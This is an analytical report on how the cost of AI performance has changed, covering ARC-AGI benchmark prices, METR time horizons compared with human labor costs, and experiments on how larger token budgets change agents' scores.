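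By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% at its lowest effort setting for $0.67 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. How far the cost per puzzle has fallen since o3 depends on the score at which the models are compared and on the estimate of o3's cost.

| Score to match | o3's cost per puzzle | Fall to $0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| About 76% | $17 (early estimate) | 25-fold |
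| About 76% | $200 (later estimate) | 300-fold |
| About 88% | $2,900 (early estimate) | 4,300-fold |
| About 88% | $20,000 (later estimate) | 30,000-fold |

The figures for 88% are so large mainly because OpenAI spent 172 times as much to gain 12 points. A price record that starts from such an expensive run will show a very large drop as soon as any model reaches the same score at a more ordinary cost. The first two rows better show how much cheaper the puzzles became.

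ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, has a shorter history but more reliable prices. The 2025 entries in the table come from ARC Prize (2025), and the 2026 entries come from ARC Prize's later posts on Opus 4.8.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Winner of the open competition | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
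| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold by the company Poetiq | 54% | about $30 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 |

Poetiq's scaffold had the model propose, check and revise its answers many times, which added 23 points and multiplied the cost by nearly 40. About six months later, a better model beat the scaffold's score at one eighteenth of the price. Small specialized systems improved too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the December 2026 competition scored 91.25% with a system that runs offline, up from 24% the year before.

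The cost of coding tasks has recently followed a similar trend. In September 2026 Willison quoted a finding by Artificial Analysis that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on an index of coding-agent tests for less than half the cost per task. Fable 5 had been on sale for about three months by then.

### What else can move the price

All these series use list prices, which combine the provider's cost of running a model with its profit margin. Suppose a model costs $4 to run and sells for $10, until a competitor forces the price down to $5. Someone reading only the price series could conclude that AI had become twice as efficient, although the chips and software hadn't changed. A provider can also sell below cost to win customers, and part of the price drop will reverse if it stops. Epoch AI thought shrinking margins might explain some of the drops but found no clear evidence of this.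 Discounts for large customers distort trends less, because a discount that stays at the same percentage lowers the price without changing how fast it falls.

Missing prices for cached text are a larger gap in the data for agents. Gundlach and colleagues had no historical rates, so they applied current ones to past SWE-bench runs, where cached text made up a significant part of the cost. Their estimate therefore misses any change in those rates, such as the 75% cut Anthropic made in September 2026.

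The number of tokens needed to reach the same score can also change a lot within a year. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about a finding by Epoch AI, describes two models that each got about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, at high effort, used 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2, at low effort, used 5 million that December. At equal token prices, the cost would have fallen by 88%, and a chart of token prices would not have shown the drop.

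Developers may also tune models to the tests. Chollet said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles (Willison 2024). A year later, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's color codes correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. The test puzzles were private, but ARC Prize believes familiarity with the public ones helped, though it couldn't measure how much. Such familiarity would make prices fall faster on the benchmark than on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI thinks training with knowledge of the benchmarks has become more common since 2024, which is also when its fastest price trends begin.

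Finally, an average score can hide what happens on hard problems. If 80 of 100 questions are easy, the price of scoring 80% depends only on the easy ones, and it can fall every year while the other 20 remain unsolved. Erol and colleagues avoid this by pricing each problem separately. A price series for one fixed score may not show results like the leveling-off they found on knowledge questions.

### The price of setting a record

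The cost of a given score fell, but the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

The questions on these benchmarks stay the same, and so does the time a person would need to answer them. The increase is therefore the kind Redwood Research warned about, where models use more compute relative to human labor. However, costs started very low. Among the models that at some point offered the best value on GPQA, the median cost of running the whole test was $0.08. The trend is also based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

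Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for price to estimate how much of the progress came from the extra spending. After the adjustment, GPQA scores among the best-value models improved about half as fast. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, progress was only 15 to 20% slower. The adjustment made no difference among the seven GPQA record holders alone, so the GPQA result depends on which models one compares.

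### Work that had no earlier price

Harder benchmarks measure prices near the limit of what models can do. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a test of 91 office tasks, such as building a financial model or a board presentation from hundreds of emails, chat messages and data files. Graders check each result against a list of requirements and rate its analysis and presentation relative to other models' work. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall rating, at a little over $31 a task. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about $0.04 a task, nearly 800 times less, but none of the cheapest models came close to the highest rating.

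Fable 5 met all the requirements on 3% of the tasks. All 91 tasks together cost about $2,800 and produced about three fully correct results, or roughly $1,000 each. With so few successes, one more would lower the cost per success to about $700, and one fewer would raise it to about $1,400.

Paying $1,000 wouldn't guarantee a customer a correct report. Fable 5 might never get some of the other tasks right, and on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%. The $1,000 also excludes the cost of checking the results to find the few correct ones. But counting only perfect results gives no value to a report that meets most of its requirements, which may be worth a good deal to someone who can fix the rest.

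Fable 5 generated an average of 139,000 output tokens per task, which would cost about $7 at list price. The other $24 or so of the bill must have paid for input, which also made up most of the Bun bill. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash generated slightly more output tokens but did far worse, so longer output doesn't guarantee better results.

By December 2026, newer Anthropic models had taken the top three places on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, an updated version of the test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an Elo rating of 1811, followed by Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Fable 5.2 at 1781. Elo ratings depend partly on comparisons with other models' work, so they're less suited to a long price series than the share of tasks a model gets fully right.

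AI models went from failing almost all of ARC-AGI-3 to solving almost all of it within half a year. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. R&D World reports that when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, every leading model it tested scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5% for about $10,000. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave these results for two scaffolds. The standard one lets the model keep written notes, while OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

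| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The adapter raised the score and cut the cost at every setting. On games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar gain for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. More reasoning also made the runs cheaper, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. The scaffold can't account for all of the improvement from Sol to Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives Sol's score in the standard scaffold as 7.8%, so Astra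 scored about 55 points higher under the same conditions.

A price series for scoring 60% on ARC-AGI-3 would have to start with Astra in September 2026, because no earlier model had reached that score at any price the testers paid. The series could show how quickly the price fell after that, but it would leave out the change between March and September, when models went from being unable to solve most of the games to solving them at a high price.

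## What time-horizon data show about cost relative to human labor

Benchmark prices show whether the same answers are getting cheaper, but few benchmarks include what a person would charge to produce them. METR's time-horizon tasks are an exception, because METR hired skilled people to attempt most of them. An analyst can divide the cost of running an agent on a task by the cost of hiring a person to do it, and see how that ratio changed as agents took on longer tasks. If the ratio has risen, part of METR's trend toward longer tasks comes from higher spending, and that part would have to stop once agents cost as much as people.

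### How long the tasks have become

METR's newest results appeared in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays an article in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that the best models can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months, so it grows about tenfold a year.

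| Model | When METR published its result | Length of task, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes (later revised to about 3.5 hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The two Claude figures appear in Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

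The individual horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few tasks long enough for the model to fail, and for many of the longest ones METR had only estimated how long a person would need. Small choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more when models solve most of the tasks. In a March note, METR (2026) explained that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. METR added much longer tasks for the November update, which should improve estimates at the top of the range.

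Growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A bias that grows with task length could still distort the trend, for instance if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people.

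The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the figure since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

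### Ord's hourly cost

Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that METR's trend leaves out cost. Over the seven years it covered, the leading models grew 4,000-fold in size, and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Researchers also made models far more efficient, so these figures don't show whether the cost of a task grew faster than its length. Ord warned that the trend might be turning into "the Formula 1 of AI performance", a record of what is possible at any price.

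Ord proposed measuring an agent's hourly cost by dividing what it costs to run on a task at its 50% horizon by the horizon's length. The hours are human working hours, so if an agent costs $10 to run on a task that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $5, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

METR's total spending on each model doesn't provide this number. METR wants to measure the best a model can do, so it lets agents run until more tokens no longer help, and sometimes far longer. Ord asked METR for its cost data and learned that the totals would mostly reflect how large a budget the testers had allowed.

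A chart in METR's report on GPT-5 offered a way around the problem. METR had run each model with a fixed token budget and then worked out what its horizon would have been at every smaller budget, counting any run that hadn't finished by then as a failure. If $H(B)$ is the horizon with a budget of $B$ dollars per task, the hourly cost is

$$c(B) = \frac{B}{H(B)}$$

Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost across the chart. Both axes are logarithmic, so each line has a slope of 1. The line for people is almost straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten.

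For each agent, Ord found the cheapest hourly line that touches its curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot. There, a 1% larger budget buys a 1% longer horizon:

$$\frac{d \ln H}{d \ln B} = 1$$

At smaller budgets the horizon grows faster than the spending, and at larger ones it grows more slowly. (Ord describes the sweet spot as the place where diminishing marginal returns set in. Strictly, they set in a little earlier, and the sweet spot is where the average return stops rising.)

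The saturation point is where the slope has dropped to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. At that point, a 10% larger budget lengthens the time horizon by only 1%, and doubling the horizon at that rate would take about 1,000 times the money. Ord calls the choice of a tenth somewhat arbitrary, but some cutoff is necessary because METR ran some models much further along the flat part of the curve than others.

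These are the hourly costs Ord read off the chart.

| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its final plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 for tasks of about 45 minutes | $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Person | $120 | about $120 |

By this measure, o3 needed a budget of about $525 for a task a programmer would do for $180, and would still fail half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord concluded that there was "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

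Ord noted that this analysis covered few models and did not plot results against release dates or calculate a trend line. Some agents submitted answers only when their budget was nearly gone, so their curves looked flat while they were still making progress. The most serious problem was the OpenAI prices, which METR had estimated from those of o1, an older and expensive model. Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. If they were a fifth as high, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its full horizon and GPT-5 would cost $24 for two-hour tasks, both well below the human rate.

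Without the OpenAI models, Ord's figures show little evidence of a rise in hourly cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 both cost about $0.40 an hour at their sweet spots, although Grok 4 came out a year later and has a much longer horizon. Two models are too few to establish a flat trend, but they suggest that much of the apparent increase depended on how METR priced o3 and GPT-5. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, still links longer horizons to greater token use, but the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest is smaller.

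Even at o3's $350 an hour, the delay before it became affordable would be limited. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and at that rate $350 would drop to $120 in six to eight months. The delay would grow, as Ord feared, only if each new model started at a higher multiple of human cost than the last.

### A bigger bill for a bigger task

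Ord's argument depends on the hourly cost rising, because a rising cost per task is harmless if tasks grow at the same rate. Ryan Greenblatt developed this point in the February 2026 Redwood Research analysis that separates doing larger tasks from spending more on each task.

Greenblatt expects an agent's horizon to grow in proportion to its budget at first, much as a person's does, because a job twice as long takes about twice as many tokens. Beyond some length the agent starts to struggle, and each further gain costs more. A better model may extend the range where this proportion holds and so do longer tasks at the same fraction of human cost. Or it may only make better use of very large budgets. Greenblatt thinks this partly explains AI systems' gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

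A reader of Greenblatt's analysis suggested comparing how fast costs and horizons double. If horizons and the cost of a task at the horizon both double every four months, the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays constant. If costs double every three months instead, the ratio doubles once a year, and agents that started at 3% of human cost would cost as much as humans in about five years.

### The cost of individual runs

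A 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data tested this more directly. Its author estimated the AI cost of individual runs and divided each by METR's figure for the human cost of the same task. For each model, the author then calculated the median ratio across successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon.

Current leading models completed these tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would have cost. This ratio didn't rise from one generation of models to the next, even though their time horizons grew from minutes to hours. The result was the same for narrower and wider ranges of task length.

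Longer horizons might still have depended on a few very expensive successes on long tasks. To test this, the author compared successful runs on tasks of different lengths and found that the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer. The successes on long tasks, which push the measured horizon up, therefore weren't unusually expensive for their length. The falling ratio doesn't show that agents are more efficient on long tasks, because they succeed on few of them, probably the cheap ones.

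The author also calculated an affordable time horizon, the longest task that an agent has at least an even chance of completing within a set fraction of human cost. For a task of length $t$ and a cost cap $x$,

$$P(\text{success within } x) = P(\text{success}) \times P(\text{cost} \le x \mid \text{success})$$

Both probabilities on the right depend on $t$. The author fitted a separate logistic curve to each because successes become rarer on longer tasks but also more affordable. For example, if an agent completes 60% of four-hour tasks and 90% of those successes cost less than the cap, it has a 54% chance of an affordable success, so four hours is still within its affordable horizon.

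The strictest cap was 1/32 of human cost, or $3.75 per hour of work at a wage of $120. Even under that cap, affordable horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024. With or without a cap, doubling times ranged from 3.0 to 3.3 months, and from 2.8 to 3.1 months for 80% reliability. The strict caps excluded some models and modestly shortened the horizons of others, such as Claude Opus 4, but the remaining models improved as quickly as the full group did without a cap.

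### Why the two methods disagree

The reanalysis and Ord's chart give very different costs for GPT-5. The table converts the results to shares of Ord's $120 wage.

| How the cost of GPT-5 was measured | Cost per hour of human work | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for a 45-minute horizon (Ord) | $13 | 11% |
| Budget for a two-hour horizon (Ord) | $120 | 100% |
| Median successful run on one- to two-hour tasks (reanalysis) | $0.65 to $1.29 | 0.5% to 1.1% |

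The median success on a one- to two-hour task cost $1.29, but GPT-5's measured horizon reached that range only when the budget exceeded $10 per task. Part of this gap comes from the o1-based prices in Ord's chart, and the rest comes from how METR calculates a horizon.

METR fits one curve to a model's results on tasks of every length, so successes on long tasks raise the estimated horizon. A hypothetical agent with a four-hour horizon might do four-hour tasks for $4 each and occasionally complete a 16-hour task for $40. A cap of $10 per task would turn those occasional successes into failures and lower the estimated horizon, perhaps to three hours, even though the agent's performance on four-hour tasks hadn't changed. Because the agent needs a $40 cap to show its full horizon, Ord's method would divide $40 by four hours and get $10 an hour, although the four-hour tasks cost only $1 an hour.

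GPT-5's results follow this pattern. With budgets under $1, its measured horizon grew mostly because it finished more tasks shorter than 16 minutes. With budgets above $10, most of the growth came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours, which lifted the horizon from about two hours to about three and a half. Dividing the required budget by the horizon overstates the median hourly cost by an estimated factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model, according to the reanalysis. An error that varies this much could easily create or hide a trend among a handful of models.

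This objection is convincing for hourly costs near an agent's full horizon, because Ord set out to find the cost of doing a task at the horizon, and a budget only caps what a run can spend. It's weaker for the sweet spots, where the reanalysis's author only suspects a similar error. Ord commented on drafts of the reanalysis, but that doesn't mean he accepts its conclusion.

### Testing the 3% figure

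The main calculation counts only successful runs, but users also pay for failed ones. Including failed runs raised the median ratio of AI to human cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which run up high costs on tasks they don't solve. The ratio hardly changed for most other models, and there was still no upward trend. At the horizon for 80% success, where failures matter less, AI cost again stayed below human cost with no trend in the ratio, although o1-preview and o1 were notably expensive.

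However, a median can hide a few very costly runs. If nine runs cost $1 each and a tenth costs $91, the median is $1, but the user pays an average of $10 per run. The affordable horizon is better evidence of average cost because a user can enforce the spending cap. If every run stops by 1/32 of human cost and half succeed, average spending per success can't exceed 1/16 of human cost, or about 6%, excluding the cost of checking the results.

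Some tasks never succeed however often an agent retries, so a firm can't buy all its work at 6% of the human cost. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a firm gives each task at the 50% horizon to an agent once, at 3% of the human cost. A person then checks the result, which costs another 10%, and does the task from scratch if the agent failed. Since the agent fails half the time, the firm pays an average of 63% of the human cost per task.

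| | Share of human cost |
|---|---|
| Agent's attempt | 3% |
| Checking | 10% |
| Person redoes the failed half | 50% |
| Total | 63% |

The firm saves 37%, and free tokens would raise the saving only to 40%. An agent that succeeded 80% of the time at the same price would raise it to 67%. For tasks like these, the agent's reliability matters far more than its price, as the reanalysis also concludes about automation in general.

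The prices in the reanalysis are rough because METR's data give only a total token count for most runs. The author multiplied that count by the simple average of the input and output prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This method could greatly overstate the cost of long jobs that reuse a lot of cached text. For the Bun rewrite, it would give about $2.4 million instead of $165,000, since more than 90% of the tokens were cheap cached input. The error on METR's much shorter runs is probably far smaller, because the author checked the method against METR's exact costs for a few tasks and found it reasonable. If the token count includes cached text, the error would still tend to overstate the cost of long runs, and so of newer models, which would make a rising ratio easier to find.

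Other errors could hide a rise. For example, OpenRouter listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's own price, which makes an older model look more expensive than it was. METR also ran different models in different scaffolds and warns that this makes their costs hard to compare. The author found no data that held the scaffold constant, but argues that scaffold differences would affect the trend only if they changed costs many times over.

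The human cost is also uncertain. METR's workers lacked the background that a regular employee would bring to each task, and METR thinks its times probably overstate what an expert in the job would need. If such an expert took a third as long, an agent's cost would rise from 3% of the human cost to 9%. But METR averages only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. It would also raise the estimated human cost, since employers pay for failed attempts too. These corrections could change the 3% figure severalfold, but they would affect all models on the same tasks alike, so they are unlikely to reveal a large rise in the ratio from one model generation to the next.

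### What more spending could add

If agents cost about 3% as much as people, users could spend about 33 times as much on each task before agents cost the same as human labor. According to the reanalysis, this room for extra spending can only bring automation sooner, because the present trend doesn't depend on it. How much sooner depends on how much extra spending lengthens agents' time horizons.

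Greenblatt suggests that where results are easy to check, eight times as much computing might double an agent's horizon. At that rate, 33 times as much would make the horizon about 3.2 times as long, which equals six months of progress at METR's latest pace. At the slope Ord used to define saturation, the same increase would lengthen the horizon by only about 40%, or less than two months of progress. Both rates are illustrative, but they suggest that heavier spending could explain only a small part of the tenfold yearly growth in horizons, because no plausible rise in the cost ratio would lengthen them nearly that much.

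Parity isn't a strict limit either. Some users may pay more for an agent than for a person because it is faster or does better work. Others will want a large discount before they reorganize their work around agents, so their spending can rise much less than 33-fold.

### From METR's tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that software can score. METR says that time horizons in other fields follow similar exponential trends but start from very different levels. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A 3% cost ratio on a five-hour programming task is therefore a poor guide to the ratio on a five-hour task in another field, where the agent may fail nearly every time.

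The gap may be large even within software research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of agents. The METR-style figures are extrapolated from ECI, an index that combines many benchmark scores. At 80% success, they were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

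This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours, and a horizon at 80% success is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a quarter of the requests inside a company were impossible for any agent, perhaps because they required access it didn't have, the agent couldn't reach 80% success at any task length. Still, lower success rates on ordinary work would greatly reduce the savings from using an agent. If the agent in the example above succeeded only a quarter of the time, the firm's total would rise from 63% to 88% of human cost, even though the agent's own price would still be 3%.

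On self-contained software tasks of up to several hours, the evidence against Ord's conclusion is fairly strong. The cost of individual runs is a better measure than the budget a model needs to show its full horizon, and the ratio stays flat when failures are counted and when the required success rate is higher. The 3% figure is much less certain than the finding that the ratio doesn't rise. That finding covers models whose horizons were measured in hours, so assuming a similar ratio for GPT-6 Astra on week-long tasks is an extrapolation. If Greenblatt is right about the shape of the curve, the first successes at a new task length may come from the part where costs climb steeply. To show whether they do, METR would need to publish the cost of each of its longest runs.

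## Experiments that vary how much an agent may spend

METR's data contain some information about budgets, but METR collected them for another purpose. Other testers have studied spending directly by giving the same models the same tasks with larger and larger budgets and plotting the results as a spending curve. Most count the budget in tokens instead of dollars.

A tester doesn't need a separate set of runs for each budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave every run a large budget and worked out the scores at smaller ones afterwards, as METR had done for its chart of GPT-5. If run $i$ first reaches a correct answer after $\kappa_i$ tokens, the score at budget $B$ with $N$ runs is

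$$S(B) = \frac{\text{number of runs with } \kappa_i \le B}{N}$$

Suppose an agent tries a task five times with a limit of 10 million tokens per run. Three runs succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the other two hit the limit. The agent's score is 20% with a limit of 1 million tokens, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million. A tester who stopped every run at 1 million would have reported four failures, and readers couldn't have known that two of those runs would have succeeded with more spending. The two runs that failed at 10 million might also have succeeded with a higher limit. Unless the score has stopped rising as the limit increases, a score from capped runs is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

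AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six hacking exercises that would each take an expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the model completed five of the six every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model completed the sixth every time as well.

Plotting a whole curve from one set of runs has the advantage that luck affects every budget equally. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, considers such comparisons the most credible basis for claims about budgets. The method assumes that an agent would have worked the same way with less money, which isn't always true. Some of METR's agents held back their answers until their budget was nearly gone, so a smaller limit might have made them answer sooner.

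### What larger budgets bought

AISI and the security firm Irregular published the first of these experiments in March 2026. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. AISI limited each run to 50 million tokens. To let the agents work that long, it used compaction, which replaces the older part of an agent's history with a summary when the history gets too long for the model to read at once. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

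Even with these budgets, runs were cheap, costing about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive because testers repeat many tasks many times.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. Each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, so extra successes become steadily more expensive. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If failed runs use their whole budget, each success takes about 40 million tokens at the smaller budget and 117 to 167 million at the larger one, depending on how much successful runs use. Doubling the budget to 100 million would add another 5.4 points, and each of those extra successes would take roughly 600 million tokens.

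The small budget doesn't necessarily give a lower cost per success, though. If the extra successes come from tasks that need more than 2 million tokens, repeating short runs will never produce them. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew. Very short runs rarely get far enough to succeed, while in very long runs money is still being spent on agents that have already made a fatal mistake. Cost per success is lowest at the budget where one more success costs as much as the average success so far.

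McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, extended the tests beyond hacking. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 (both 2025) to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (early 2026), on five benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks from each. Every model tried every task ten times, and in half of those runs it learned whether each answer was correct. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run ended early if it kept repeating itself. The table compares the budgets that published tests typically use with the largest budget in the experiment. (The last column is calculated from the others and assumes that scores rise with the logarithm of the budget.)

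| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
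| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look tiny because testers already allow millions of tokens on them. But when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, AISI found a gain of about 25% on the software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions (with a limit of 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam). TerminalBench scores were also still rising at the end of the experiment. They rose 1.3 points with a budget only 37% larger than the typical one, so the return to spending was nearly as high as on FrontierMath.

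These averages hide large differences between models. The two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On FrontierMath, the gain of 11.7 points has a margin of error of 11.0 points and is based on only 12 problems.

### Where more spending did nothing

HealthBench was the clear exception. All six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, and giving them 600 times as many added almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a model can use them to search, revise or test its work. An agent that writes a program can run it, see an error and fix it, but the models answering HealthBench's medical questions had no tools and nothing to test their answers against.

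The result applies to one way of spending money. When McFadyen and colleagues split each HealthBench budget among ten independent attempts and counted the best one, the share of questions with a good answer (one that scored above the median) rose from 50% to 78%. But picking the best answer requires a way to grade all ten, and the experiment used doctors' scoring guides, which a patient wouldn't have. Without such guides, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

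How best to divide a budget depends on the work:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs, same total budget |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Splitting the budget across several runs helped less with newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run. This conflicts with the simple cost-per-success formula, which assumes that the money spent on a failed attempt is lost and that the next attempt starts from scratch. For the newest models on hard problems, spending more on the current run may work better than starting a new one.

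Feedback also mattered. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right and by 9 points when it wasn't. Even the 9-point gain is overstated, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. Some of these curves therefore show what a buyer would get with a free and reliable way to check answers, which is realistic for code with good tests but much less so for expert advice.

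*Beyond Success Rate* measured budgets in dollars and found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose with spending. But on BOTS, a benchmark where the agent works as a defender, spending more and using tools more did not meaningfully improve results. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on BOTS at a lower cost than some weaker models.

A limit on time can hide ability in the same way as a limit on tokens. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two scaffolds, Codex and Terminus-2, on TerminalBench. OpenAI's models did much better in Codex at the standard time limit, mostly because Terminus-2 was slower. Most of the gap closed when the testers allowed 32 times as long. Some small open models also solved more tasks with more time, but their scores leveled off at a lower level, which suggests a real limit on their ability.

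### How many tokens a longer task needs

Spending curves keep rising partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI examined 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking exercises. For each one, it found the smallest number of tokens that any agent had used to complete it, and compared that with the time $t$ a skilled person would need. The two follow a power law,

$$\text{tokens} = a\,t^{\gamma}$$

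where $a$ is a constant and the exponent $\gamma$ is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If a token costs $p$ and a person earns $w$ an hour, the cost ratio is

$$\frac{p\,a\,t^{\gamma}}{w\,t} = \frac{p\,a}{w}\,t^{\gamma-1}$$

If the exponent is 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, and the agent costs the same fraction of a person's wage. If the exponent is smaller, the agent gets cheaper relative to a person as tasks get longer. The table starts from a ratio of 3% on one-hour tasks, close to the ratio in the reanalysis of METR's runs for tasks near models' horizons.

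| Exponent | 1-hour task | 10-hour task | 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| 1.0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1.7 | 3% | 15% | 75% |

The last row is there because AISI's illustration doesn't match its exponent. AISI says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. From a minute to an hour, human time grows 60-fold and tokens a thousandfold, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. That exponent would reverse the conclusion, because agents would lose most of their cost advantage on tasks of a few weeks.

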